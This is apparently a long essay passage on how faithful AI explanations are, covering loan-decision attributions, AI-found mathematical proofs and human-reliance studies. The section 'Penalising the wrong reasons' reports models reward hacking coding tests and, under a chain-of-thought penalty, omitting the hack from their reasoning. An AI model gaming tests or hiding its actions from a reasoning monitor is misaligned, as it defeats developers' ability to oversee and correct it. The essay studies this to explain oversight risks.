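When an explanation omits a cause, the model may have failed to describe how it used the information rather than hidden it. To distinguish these possibilities, Mayne and colleagues calculated a relative risk for each feature of a question. This is the rate of highly misleading explanations among pairs of questions that differed in that feature, divided by the rate among pairs that did not. A value above 1 means that explanations mislead more often when that feature changes. If models were hiding social bias, sensitive features should have high values. On the task of predicting people's incomes,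 the value was about 1.4 for education and 1.25 for occupation, but about 1.0 for sex, race and age. In the moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, people's social value raised the risk only slightly, to about 1.1. The researchers conclude that most of the unfaithfulness comes from difficulty in describing how a model uses the features that matter most to the task. This seems plausible, though the low figures for sex and race could also mean that the models hardly used them on the income task, so there was no bias to hide.

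### Penalising the wrong reasons

Training can turn an ordinary omission into concealment. For example, developers might train a model to write programs, with honest attempts passing the tests 60% of the time. The model can also pass every time by reward hacking, such as copying the expected answers into its program. Its chain of thought often mentions the hack, so the developers deduct half a point whenever it does.

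| What the model does | Average reward before the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts the task honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hacks the tests and mentions it | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Hacks the tests without mentioning it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Training makes whatever earns the most reward more common. Before the penalty, the model gained nothing by leaving the hack out of its reasoning. With the penalty, leaving it out earns half a point more than stating it, so a hidden hack earns more than either an open hack or honest work. The penalty may still help at first, because honest work now earns more than an open hack and the model may not yet have produced many hidden ones. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that adding a check on the chain of thought to the reward improved models when the optimisation was light.

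Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for hacking accidentally reached the model's written reasoning during the run. According to measurements quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

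If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who tracked only the vocabulary would have thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. This was only one small run, so the size of the effect may differ in others.

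Google uses the case to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This policy removes one incentive for concealment, but the reasoning can still be incomplete. It already failed to mention about a ninth of the hacks when the run began. A regulator that fines lenders for citing postcodes, without checking whether they use them, creates the same incentive, and lenders will leave postcodes out of their letters even if they still use them.

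A model may also be able to control what it writes in its reasoning without any such penalty. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scores higher than all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark for this ability. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not exist yet. Some models may also write down less of their reasoning. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers think this is true of OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes.

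### Can a rationalisation still be informative?

One reply to these findings is that an unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Mayne and colleagues found that language models' self-explanations help predictors on average. Even at the end of Google's run, nearly two-thirds of the hacks appeared in the model's reasoning, so a developer who read it would have caught most of them.

The reply is right that people should keep reading these accounts, but it does not show that the reasons in them are real. A good rationalisation also helps people predict decisions, because it has to fit most of them to be believable. The stand-in that more than halved the apparent gap between men and women would have correctly predicted 90.8% of the model's outputs. It would fail mainly in the cases that reveal the bias, which count for little in a test that averages over ordinary cases.

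A model's admission that it used a hack is good evidence that it did, because training seldom rewards a model for admitting to something it did not do. A developer should still check the program for the hack. If the model doesn't mention a hack, that is much weaker evidence that it didn't use one, especially if training has penalised admissions.

Telling a reason from a rationalisation takes two experiments. The first changes only the stated reason, and the decision should change. The second keeps the stated reason but changes a factor the explanation left out, and the decision should stay the same. Ben's letter passes the first test, because he would get the loan if his debts were low. It fails the second, because he would also get the loan with his debts unpaid if he lived in a favoured postcode. His debts were a real reason for the refusal, but the letter wrongly gives them as the only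 one.

The hint test is a version of the second experiment, and so is the dilemma in which GPT-5.2 stopped applying its stated principle when the men and women changed places.

These experiments require someone who suspects the missing factor and has access to the model. Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner with such access might as well test the decisions directly, which makes the explanation redundant. This is largely true if she only wants to know whether the lender discriminates, but to check whether it told Ben the truth, she needs the letter, which gives the factors to hold constant.

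She may not need to run the model. If high debt were the whole reason for refusing Ben, the lender would also have refused other people with high incomes and high debts, but its records would show that it lent to the ones in favoured postcodes.

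## Is there value in an explanation that is simply satisfying?

Ben wants a loan, so finding the lender's letter satisfying is bad for him if it makes him stop questioning the decision before he asks about his postcode. The last purpose on Keil's list, aesthetic pleasure, instead concerns people who only want to understand something better, such as a game, a proof or a painting.

Keil and Wilson describe a newcomer to cricket who asks an enthusiast to explain the game. Suppose the captain moves a fielder very close to the batsman. At first the newcomer sees only a man walking across the grass. Once he knows that the ball is bouncing awkwardly and may pop up for a catch, he sees the move as a threat to the batsman. The explanation benefits him by making his afternoon more interesting.

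The explanation still has to be true. If the newcomer learned later that the cricket enthusiast had made it all up, he would feel cheated, however much he had enjoyed himself. A ghost story can please us without being true, but the newcomer wanted to understand cricket, and a false explanation would only make him feel that he did.

### "Hmm" and "aha"

In a 1998 paper called "Explanation as Orgasm", the psychologist Alison Gopnik offered an evolutionary reason why explanations feel good. Sexual pleasure leads animals to reproduce even though they aren't trying to have offspring. Gopnik argued that the pleasure of explanation similarly leads people, especially young children, to work out what causes what, even if they only want the pleasure. *Explanations as orgasms*, a blog post about her paper, describes "hmm" as the curiosity that starts the search for an explanation and "aha" as the agreeable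 feeling of finding one.

If Gopnik is right, the pleasure is valuable even when nobody has a use for a particular explanation, because it keeps people looking for explanations. Lombrozo takes a similar view in *The Instrumental Value of Explanations* and describes an experiment in which people studied eight alien robots, four of each of two kinds. An obvious rule sorted 75% of the robots correctly, and a subtler one sorted all of them. Most people found the obvious rule. People who had to explain why each robot belonged to its kind were more likely to find the subtler one than those who described the robots, thought aloud or studied them freely. But when no rule covered every robot, having to explain slowed people's learning.

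The main objection to relying on this pleasure is that people can feel "aha" without having understood anything. In 2002 Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After trying to write out step by step how some of the devices worked, people rated their understanding lower. Ratings fell much less when people had to recount the plot of a film or describe a procedure, so the overconfidence seems to be specific to how things work. Explanations of AI can have the same effect, as with the people in Baer and colleagues' heatmap experiment who felt they understood a system they could barely predict.

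Keil and Wilson point out that people who cannot write out an explanation can often pick it out of several similar ones, so they may still have understood it. The objection does not refute Gopnik's theory either, since a pleasure that usually rewards the right thing could still have evolved, just as sexual pleasure did even though sex often produces no offspring. But the theory is no reason to trust a particular "aha". The cricket spectator can watch the next ball and find out that he was wrong, but someone who enjoys a wrong explanation of a black-box model may never learn that it is wrong.

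### Proofs that show why

In mathematics, a proof can settle whether a statement is true, so if mathematicians are still dissatisfied with a correct proof, they must want something else. A school formula illustrates what that might be:

$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

One proof starts by checking that the formula holds when *n* is 1. If it holds for some number *n*, adding the next number to both sides gives

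$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2} + (n+1) = \frac{(n+1)(n+2)}{2}$$

which is the same formula for *n* + 1. It therefore holds for 2, then for 3, and so on for ever. The proof is airtight, but somebody had to supply the formula first, and the reader does not find out where it came from.

Another proof starts with the sum written out from 1 to *n*, and the same sum written underneath from *n* down to 1. Each of the *n* columns adds up to *n* + 1, so the two rows together make *n*(*n* + 1), and one row is half of that. This proof shows why the formula is true and gives the reader a method that works for other sums. For 5 + 8 + 11 + 14, each of the four columns adds up to 19, so the sum is half of 76, or 38.

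The difference between proving a theorem and explaining why it is true became a subject of public dispute in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries sharing a border have the same colour. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and had a computer check them. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that no mathematician could survey the whole proof, so anyone who accepted it was relying on a kind of experiment. Others complained that the proof did not show why four colours are enough.

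A better check could answer Tymoczko's worry but not the other complaint. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that a computer program could check from beginning to end. This left very little room for error, but the argument still went through hundreds of cases and did little to help anyone understand why the number is four.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish two notions of proof. A *logical* proof is a chain of steps that a machine can check. An *intelligible* proof contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, pass on and use again. They think a real solution needs both, and they note that intelligible arguments can fail too. In the 1990s, critics of the mathematician William Thurston complained that a great insight with an incomplete proof could block progress in a field, because others could neither rely on the result nor get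 much credit for completing the proof. In the past, nobody could write an enormous logical proof without first having some of the key ideas, but with AI this is no longer guaranteed.

### Seventeen million lines

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all of the Lean proofs and checking that they were consistent, without understanding any of them.

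A readable paper may not explain the proof that a computer checked. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen of OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The study found that the proof checked in Lean did not correspond to the written one. A reader might enjoy the written argument and trust the computer's check without realising that the computer had checked a different argument. The written explanation is plausible and the result is correct, but the explanation is not faithful to the proof that established the result.

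Mathematicians have had a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that specialists understand since Andrew Wiles's work in the 1990s, so the computer-checked proof that Anthropic published in September mainly added certainty.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was certified before its ideas had been explained. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, describes the hypothesis as the claim that prime numbers look random, but their distribution never strays too far from an expected pattern. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof after several independent programs had checked it, and looked forward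 to work that would explain its ideas. A written version ran to about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Terence Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted proofs announced that day by how well people had "digested" them. A proof about one set of fluid equations came first because people could read it. A second fluid proof had a clear strategy but still needed a proper write-up, and the Riemann proof came last.

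Much of the value of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not depend on anyone understanding it. Yates notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...", and all of these now hold without the "if". But although they already knew the proof was correct, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Jack Thorne talk about it, as Plus Maths reports in *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

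De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof normally lets a mathematician believe a result without trusting anyone else, because she could in principle check it herself. Nobody can do that with a proof of 17 million lines. This loss seems smaller than they suggest. They accept that mathematicians already rely on colleagues for results outside their own fields, and a set of independent checking programs is probably more reliable than a tired referee. "Empty" is also too strong for a proof that settled hundreds of other questions. Their better argument is that mathematicians want to know why the theorem is true, and checking the proof doesn't explain that.

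Mathematicians disagree more about what a satisfying explanation is for than about whether they want one. Yates compares mathematics to art, which can be worth making even if many people see no use for it, and retells the story of a student who asked Euclid what he would gain from his lessons. Euclid had a servant give the student three coins and threw him out. Tao (2026) gave a more practical reason in a post from early September. He wrote that an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem would hardly change weather forecasting, and he feared that an AI solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

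In proofs, pleasure and usefulness are hard to separate because the same feature often provides both. The pairing trick is more satisfying than the first proof of the school formula and, unlike that proof, works on other sums.

### What a shorter proof adds

Six days after Alpöge's release, the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times) reported in *Claude再推進黎曼猜想研究* (2026) that the Anthropic researcher Luke Sernau and colleagues had used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of its original length. The shorter proof also passed the computer's checks. Cutting a proof is informative because whatever the researchers removed cannot be the reason the theorem is true. But at 50 lines to a page, the shorter version would still run to about 1,500 pages of code.

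To explain the proof, someone has to pick out its main ideas. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, does this in three steps. In its technical form, the hypothesis is that the zeros of a particular function (the points where it equals 0) all lie on one vertical line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The first step shows that certain weighted sums over the prime numbers stay below a limit across whole ranges of numbers, and that such ranges occur however far out one looks. The second shows that a zero to the right of the line would eventually push a sum over the limit, so there are none on that side. The third is that zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line, so there are none to the left either.

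Someone who follows these steps has a rough idea of why the theorem is true, provided that the limit in the first step holds. Nearly all the difficulty is in proving that limit, and the guide lists the many advanced tools required. In *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, Holtz (2026) gives a short derivation of the theorem but states that it does not prove the arithmetic bound it needs. Less than two weeks after the release, people could therefore read good explanations of how the rest of the argument fits together, but they still had to trust the computer for the hardest part.

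Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, writes that in the years after an important proof, mathematicians normally restate the result in its natural generality, connect it to related results and find "its right proof rather than its first proof". Students learn this later proof. Tao considers this stage the most valuable, partly because many applications become possible only afterwards. He also includes lasting works of aesthetic value among the goals of mathematics.

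He warns, however, that a proof can be too pleasant to read. When a human author has struggled with a step, the text usually shows it, perhaps in an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma (a small result proved along the way), so readers know where to slow down. AI tools often remove these signs and make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. Tao learned to think like the mathematician Jean Bourgain by struggling through Bourgain's difficult papers, and eventually sought them out. This is only one mathematician's recollection, but it fits what Rozenblit and Keil found, because a reader who never gets stuck has no occasion to notice what he has not understood.

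### Lessons from AlphaZero

People still play chess, although computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s. To explain why, De Toffoli and Duede draw on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's distinction between the aim of a game and the purpose of playing it. The aim of the party game Twister is to stay upright longer than everyone else, but hardly anybody plays it for that reason. In deeper games, too, a person can achieve something by playing well, even if they lose. A chess player might therefore enjoy understanding a computer's idea even if it never helps her win.

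*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), by Lisa Schut and colleagues, examined whether people can understand new ideas found in an AI system. The researchers studied AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself rather than from human games. They searched its activations for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from weaker ones it rejected. They treated each pattern as a possible concept and kept only those that were new and teachable. A concept counted as new if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones. To test whether it was teachable, they trained a weaker version of the program on positions that illustrated it, then checked whether that version chose AlphaZero's moves more often in other positions.

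Four leading grandmasters each chose moves in positions that illustrated several concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and then chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often in the new positions than in the original ones.

Four players are a very small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with unusual positions. The study also measured the players' moves, so it is better evidence that the grandmasters could predict AlphaZero's moves than that they appreciated its ideas. But it is encouraging that they learned anything, because nobody put the concepts into words for them and they had to find the ideas in the examples, much as Tao had to find Bourgain's.

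### Labels on the gallery wall

An explanation of a painting may increase understanding without increasing pleasure. In a 2006 experiment, Helmut Leder and colleagues showed people paintings with different kinds of title. Titles that suggested an interpretation helped people understand abstract paintings but did not make them like the paintings more. Descriptive titles helped understanding more when people saw a painting for only one second, while interpretive titles helped more at ten seconds. The evidence on pleasure is mixed, since Keith Millis had reported in 2001 that interpretive titles did improve people's aesthetic experience of pictures. The text on a gallery wall is also much longer than a title, and the extra length could help more or get in the way.

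Explaining something can even make people value it less. *Explanations as orgasms* describes experiments from 2005 in which Jesse Preston and Nicholas Epley asked people either to explain a belief or to think of things the belief could explain. Those who explained it rated it less valuable. The same happened when religious people had to explain the existence of God. These results give some support to people who would rather not have a favourite picture explained to them, although the experiments were about beliefs, not pictures, and the participants did not report how they felt.

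Arora and Sarkar (2023), in *On the Injunction of XAIxArt*, argue that explanation is the wrong thing to demand of art made with AI. They say that when a model makes decisions about people's lives, the decision-maker owes those people an explanation, but it is unclear what explanation anyone would be owed for a picture. An explanation could cover the technique, AI in general or the picture itself, and each would serve a different purpose. They regard the curator's note beside a work as an ornament. It raises the work's standing by placing it in art history, but it also suggests that the gallery does not trust the work to stand on its own. Their example is a visitor to a contemporary exhibition who wonders whether an ordinary object is part of the show and, seeing no label, decides that it is not.

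They would prefer what they call *sense-making*, in which viewers make sense of the work by encountering it and the text becomes part of the experience. For instance, an AI might write the labels, and its mistakes could suggest connections no curator had in mind. They present no evidence that viewers would enjoy this more, and the newcomer to cricket is a fair counterexample to the idea that an explanation always stands outside the experience, since the explanation changed what he saw on the field. But their argument is reasonable for a viewer who wants only to enjoy a picture. A label full of invented connections is useful to her if it makes her look longer and she knows the connections are invented. The same label would not help a painter who recognises her own style in the picture and wants to know whether the developers trained the model on her work.

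## Why can one explanation not serve every purpose?

An explanation of a loan decision can suit one reader and be useless to another. Suppose Ana applies to the same lender as Ben. Like Ben after his pay rise, she has a high income, high debt and an unfavoured postcode, so the model scores her 0.4 and the lender refuses her.

Ana's debt has a Shapley value of −0.4 and her postcode −0.1, measured against the reference applicant, who scores 0.9. Her income has a value of zero because the reference applicant's is just as high. In her case, these values also match the effects of changing one input at a time. As with Ben, either low debt (a score of 0.8) or a favoured postcode (0.5) would be enough for approval.

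Several people may ask why the lender refused Ana. The clerk who writes the refusal notice needs the main reason and can fairly name her debt, which accounts for four-fifths of the gap. Ana wants to know what to do next, and the useful advice is also about debt, since paying some of it off is usually easier than moving house. An auditor looking for discrimination needs to know about the postcode, which has a small Shapley value but decides the outcome for every applicant with a high income and high debt. If Ana takes the lender to court, the judge will ask who included postcodes in the model and whether they considered the effect on people like her. Analysing the formula cannot answer those questions.

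With only three inputs, two sentences about Ana's application could satisfy everyone except the judge. Her debt lowered her score by 0.4 and her postcode lowered it by 0.1. Changing either would have got her the loan. Real models have far more inputs, so somebody has to decide what to leave out of the explanation. Somebody also has to choose an explanation method, and that choice may suit the lender better than Ana.

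### What a short account leaves out

Any readable explanation of a large model leaves something out, which *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) describes as a trade-off between completeness and understandability. What it can safely leave out depends on the reader. According to *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026), clinicians in a hospital typically need to inspect how each input contributed to a prediction, while patients need an accessible account that does not alarm them. Zhong adds that a developer may want to check the quality of the data. An explanation written for the patient would omit most of what the clinician and the developer need.

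Sending Ana everything wouldn't necessarily solve the lender's problem, because people don't always read what they get. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI system's suggestion, in most cases with an explanation, and then made a final choice. The researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of those who saw that explanation missed the instruction. This figure probably exaggerates the problem. The researchers admit that they hid the instruction too well, and it came with the easiest case, where the AI agreed with what everyone had already chosen. But people also spent less than five seconds on the explanation in about 45% of cases, and they took roughly half as long when the AI agreed with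 them as when it didn't.

Skimming did not make them worse at the task. Final choices made in less than two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took more than twenty seconds, perhaps because people spent longer on the hard cases. A glance may be enough for someone who only wants the right answer. But if Ana glances at a list of forty factors, she will see the debts at the top and miss the postcode near the bottom, which an auditor will find because an auditor's job is to read the whole list.

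### Methods that answer different questions

Even if everyone agreed on an explanation's length, different methods would produce different explanations. Instead of calculating Shapley values, the lender could fit a weighted sum around Ana, much as LIME does, using her case and the three that differ from it in one input. That gives 0.1 + 0.3*I* + 0.4*D* + 0.1*P*.

| Input | Shapley value against the reference applicant | Weight in the sum fitted around Ana |
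|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 0.3 |
| Debt | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Postcode | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Both columns are correct. The Shapley values compare Ana with the reference applicant, and in that comparison her income contributes nothing. The weights show how far each input can move her score, and income can move it a good deal. If she lost her job, her score would fall to 0.1. The Shapley values suit the refusal notice, which should not give a high income as a reason for refusing her. The weights are more useful to Ana if she is thinking of leaving her job before she reapplies.

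Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanation methods disagree. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared about whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same sign. They did not expect the raw numbers to match, since the methods use different scales. One of them had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against refusing the loan.

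Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into scores. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of features that two explanations *A* and *B* have in common among their *k* most important:

$$\text{Feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

Ana's two most important features are debt and postcode in one column of the table, and debt and income in the other. The lists share one feature out of two, so the feature agreement is 1/2. A stricter score, rank agreement, counts a feature only if it has the same position in both lists.

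The researchers then applied six methods to models for four datasets. For a neural network that classified news stories, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 across the top 11 words. Another network predicted criminal defendants' risk scores from seven facts about each person. For some defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation, so facts that one method ranked near the top tended to be near the bottom of the other's ranking. Disagreement was generally stronger on a dataset with twenty facts about each of 1,000 loan applicants.

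Explanation methods sometimes agree closely. On photographs divided into large regions, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90. But two gradient methods that worked pixel by pixel had a correlation of 0.001, so agreement on one kind of data does not show that methods will agree on another.

Practitioners have no settled way to choose when explanation methods disagree. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. People often went by a method's reputation or picked the explanation that better matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, seven used rules of thumb such as a favourite method, five had no solution, and only two suggested measuring a property such as faithfulness. The sample is small, but relying on intuition is a bad way to diagnose a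 fault, because a faithful explanation of a faulty model ought to look wrong.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, with developers able to adjust the amount of disagreement. This may spare developers some confusion, but it would not help Ana. Her two lists differ because they answer different questions, and she may want both answers.

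### What an attribution cannot reveal

For some questions, a whole family of methods may give no usable answer. Imagine two lenders that score applicants by income alone. Both give 0.4 to an applicant who earns £30,000 and 0.8 to a reference applicant who earns £50,000. The first lender's score rises steadily between those incomes, while the second's dips just above £30,000 before it climbs. SHAP has to assign the whole difference to income, so it gives −0.4 for both lenders. A £2,000 pay rise would raise the applicant's score with the first lender and lower it with the second, but she could not tell from the −0.4 which would happen.

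Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem extends to every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference cases. It is *linear* if each input's attribution depends only on that input's own effect whenever the model adds up separate effects of its inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

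The core of the proof is a construction like the two lenders. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any attribution, and any way the output might respond to small changes in a feature, there is a model with both. Someone who has only the attribution therefore cannot work out the response. If she tries to use it to detect some behaviour, such as the score rising with income, then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

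Sensitivity is the chance that someone reading the attribution detects the behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance that they rule it out when the model doesn't, each for the least favourable model. No rule for reading the attributions can make the two add up to more than 1. Someone who ignores the attribution can reach that limit by tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 for both, or by always answering "yes", which gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

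The theorem assumes that the inputs vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, so it does not cover Ana's yes-or-no inputs. It also assumes that some of the reference cases lie outside the small range that the question is about, and that the model comes from a class flexible enough to take the required shape, as neural networks of reasonable size can. Someone who knows more about the model can infer more from its attributions. For example, if she knows that it is a plain weighted sum, SHAP will give her the right direction.

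Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary cases, since a guarantee about the worst case might not matter much if the worst case were rare. They trained networks on eight standard datasets, including one of credit applications, and used attributions to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did much better on images.

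The result shows that two of Ana's needs conflict. Completeness makes Shapley values attractive for a refusal notice, because the reasons add up to the whole shortfall. But advice is about what happens when someone makes a small change, and values that must account for the distance to a far-off reference applicant may not reflect that. Professionals can confuse the two as well. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values close to zero as showing that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the measured survival benefit, though even a value of exactly zero does not establish this.

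Their alternative is to run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. This works, but the number of runs it needs depends on the question. Suppose the output can never change faster than the inputs do, and someone wants to know whether a 5% change in a feature can shift the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random tries give a better than 90% chance of detecting such a shift for one feature, but ten features together require roughly 20,000 tries.

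### When the lender would rather not say

A longer explanation and a better method would not help Ana if the lender did not want her to know about the postcode. The lender could give her a true reason that she would accept and omit the one she might challenge, as in Ben's letter.

This conflict is harder to police because there is no agreed way to choose between methods. A lender that picks whichever method ranks postcodes lowest can truthfully say that data scientists often choose by preference. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and 20 wanted their explanations to increase trust, which is not what Ana needs if she wants to challenge the decision. Only three mentioned complying with regulations.

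The two sides can also want different things when both act in good faith. A doctor may leave out a frightening detail that the patient would have wanted to know. The lender may worry that if it publishes how much a favoured postcode helps, some applicants will give a relative's address. That is a fair reason to withhold the whole formula, but a weak reason to hide from Ana that her postcode counted.

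### Clear models and missed mistakes

An explanation can serve one purpose well and make another harder to achieve, even when nobody has a reason to hide anything. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some people saw a clear model, which showed how much it added or subtracted for each feature, and others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model used either two features or eight. The researchers chose the apartments so that, with one exception, the two-feature and eight-feature models made the same predictions.

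The first two experiments tested how well people could predict a model's outputs. People who saw the clear two-feature model did best. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, so they could do the sum themselves. People who saw the clear eight-feature model did worst, even worse than people who saw none of the model's workings. This is further evidence against sending Ana everything.

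The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it much too high because of the bathrooms. In the first experiment, people who saw a clear model corrected this mistake less than people who saw a black box. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

One possible cause is that the two purposes interfered directly. In both experiments, people had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. Those who understood the clear model guessed its inflated price more accurately, and may have stayed close to that figure. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because people with the clear model still corrected less in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing step. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. The difference essentially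 disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms.

This difference did not appear in the third experiment, where people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. The harm therefore seems real but preventable. The coefficients that hindered laypeople in pricing apartments also helped experts find a weakness in the model. The researchers noticed from them that the model overvalued bathrooms, and used this to design the unusual apartments.

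### Accepting advice, right or wrong

Explanations can also persuade people to take bad advice. Many earlier studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it would have looked like an improvement. They instead chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could catch some of the other's mistakes.

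Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test. Some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and others also saw an explanation. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. With beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time without an explanation and 88% with an explanation of the AI's answer.

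This small difference combines two larger, opposing effects. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, which helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, explaining its answer lowered people's accuracy on beer reviews and logic questions but raised it by 5% on book reviews, perhaps because people could easily see most of the AI's mistakes there for themselves. Explanations do not always lead to blind agreement, but they are least likely to do so when people need little help.

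Bansal and colleagues tried to fix this by explaining the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less in those cases, but they did not become significantly more accurate, because doubting an answer does not reveal the right one. Still, 70% of people given expert-written explanations of this kind found the AI useful for judging beer reviews, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

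*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 33 studies in which people had to classify something correctly. The table gives the average gains in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared.

| Comparison | Participants | Average gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
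| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If people's scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.52 puts the average person with help ahead of about 70% of people without it. A gain of 0.09 puts the average person with explanations ahead of about 54% of people who had the advice alone, where 50% would mean no gain. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice. Even the 0.09 may be too high, because the largest gains came from the weakest studies. Without the studies Haag rated at high risk of bias, the estimate falls to 0.07 and is compatible with zero.

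No type of explanation was reliably better than the others. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Haag suggests that an explanation's benefit depends on how well it fits the task, which is plausible, but the analysis did not measure fit. Bansal's results suggest that the average gain may also be small because losses when the AI is wrong partly offset gains when it is right.

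Haag's figures measure only whether people classified things correctly. They are a strong reason not to expect better diagnoses from adding explanations to a doctor's screen, but they have no bearing on whether an explanation would help Ana challenge the lender.

Other attempts to make people rely on AI only when it is right have also had mixed results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that the intervention helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

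### Separate explanations for separate readers

One remedy is to write several explanations of the same decision. *Who Are You Explaining To?* distinguishes the evidence behind an explanation from the way someone communicates it. Following this distinction, the lender could keep a single record of Ana's case, with her inputs, her score, the reference applicant and the effect of changing each input. The refusal notice, the advice and the auditor's report could all draw on that record, so they would not contradict one another.

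This deals well with the conflict over content, since nobody has to read what they don't need. But it can worsen the conflict of interest, because a lender with something to hide could tell Ana about her debts and show the regulator only overall approval rates. The auditor should therefore see the letters as well as the record. Ana may also want advice now and grounds for a complaint later, so she should be able to ask for the fuller version.

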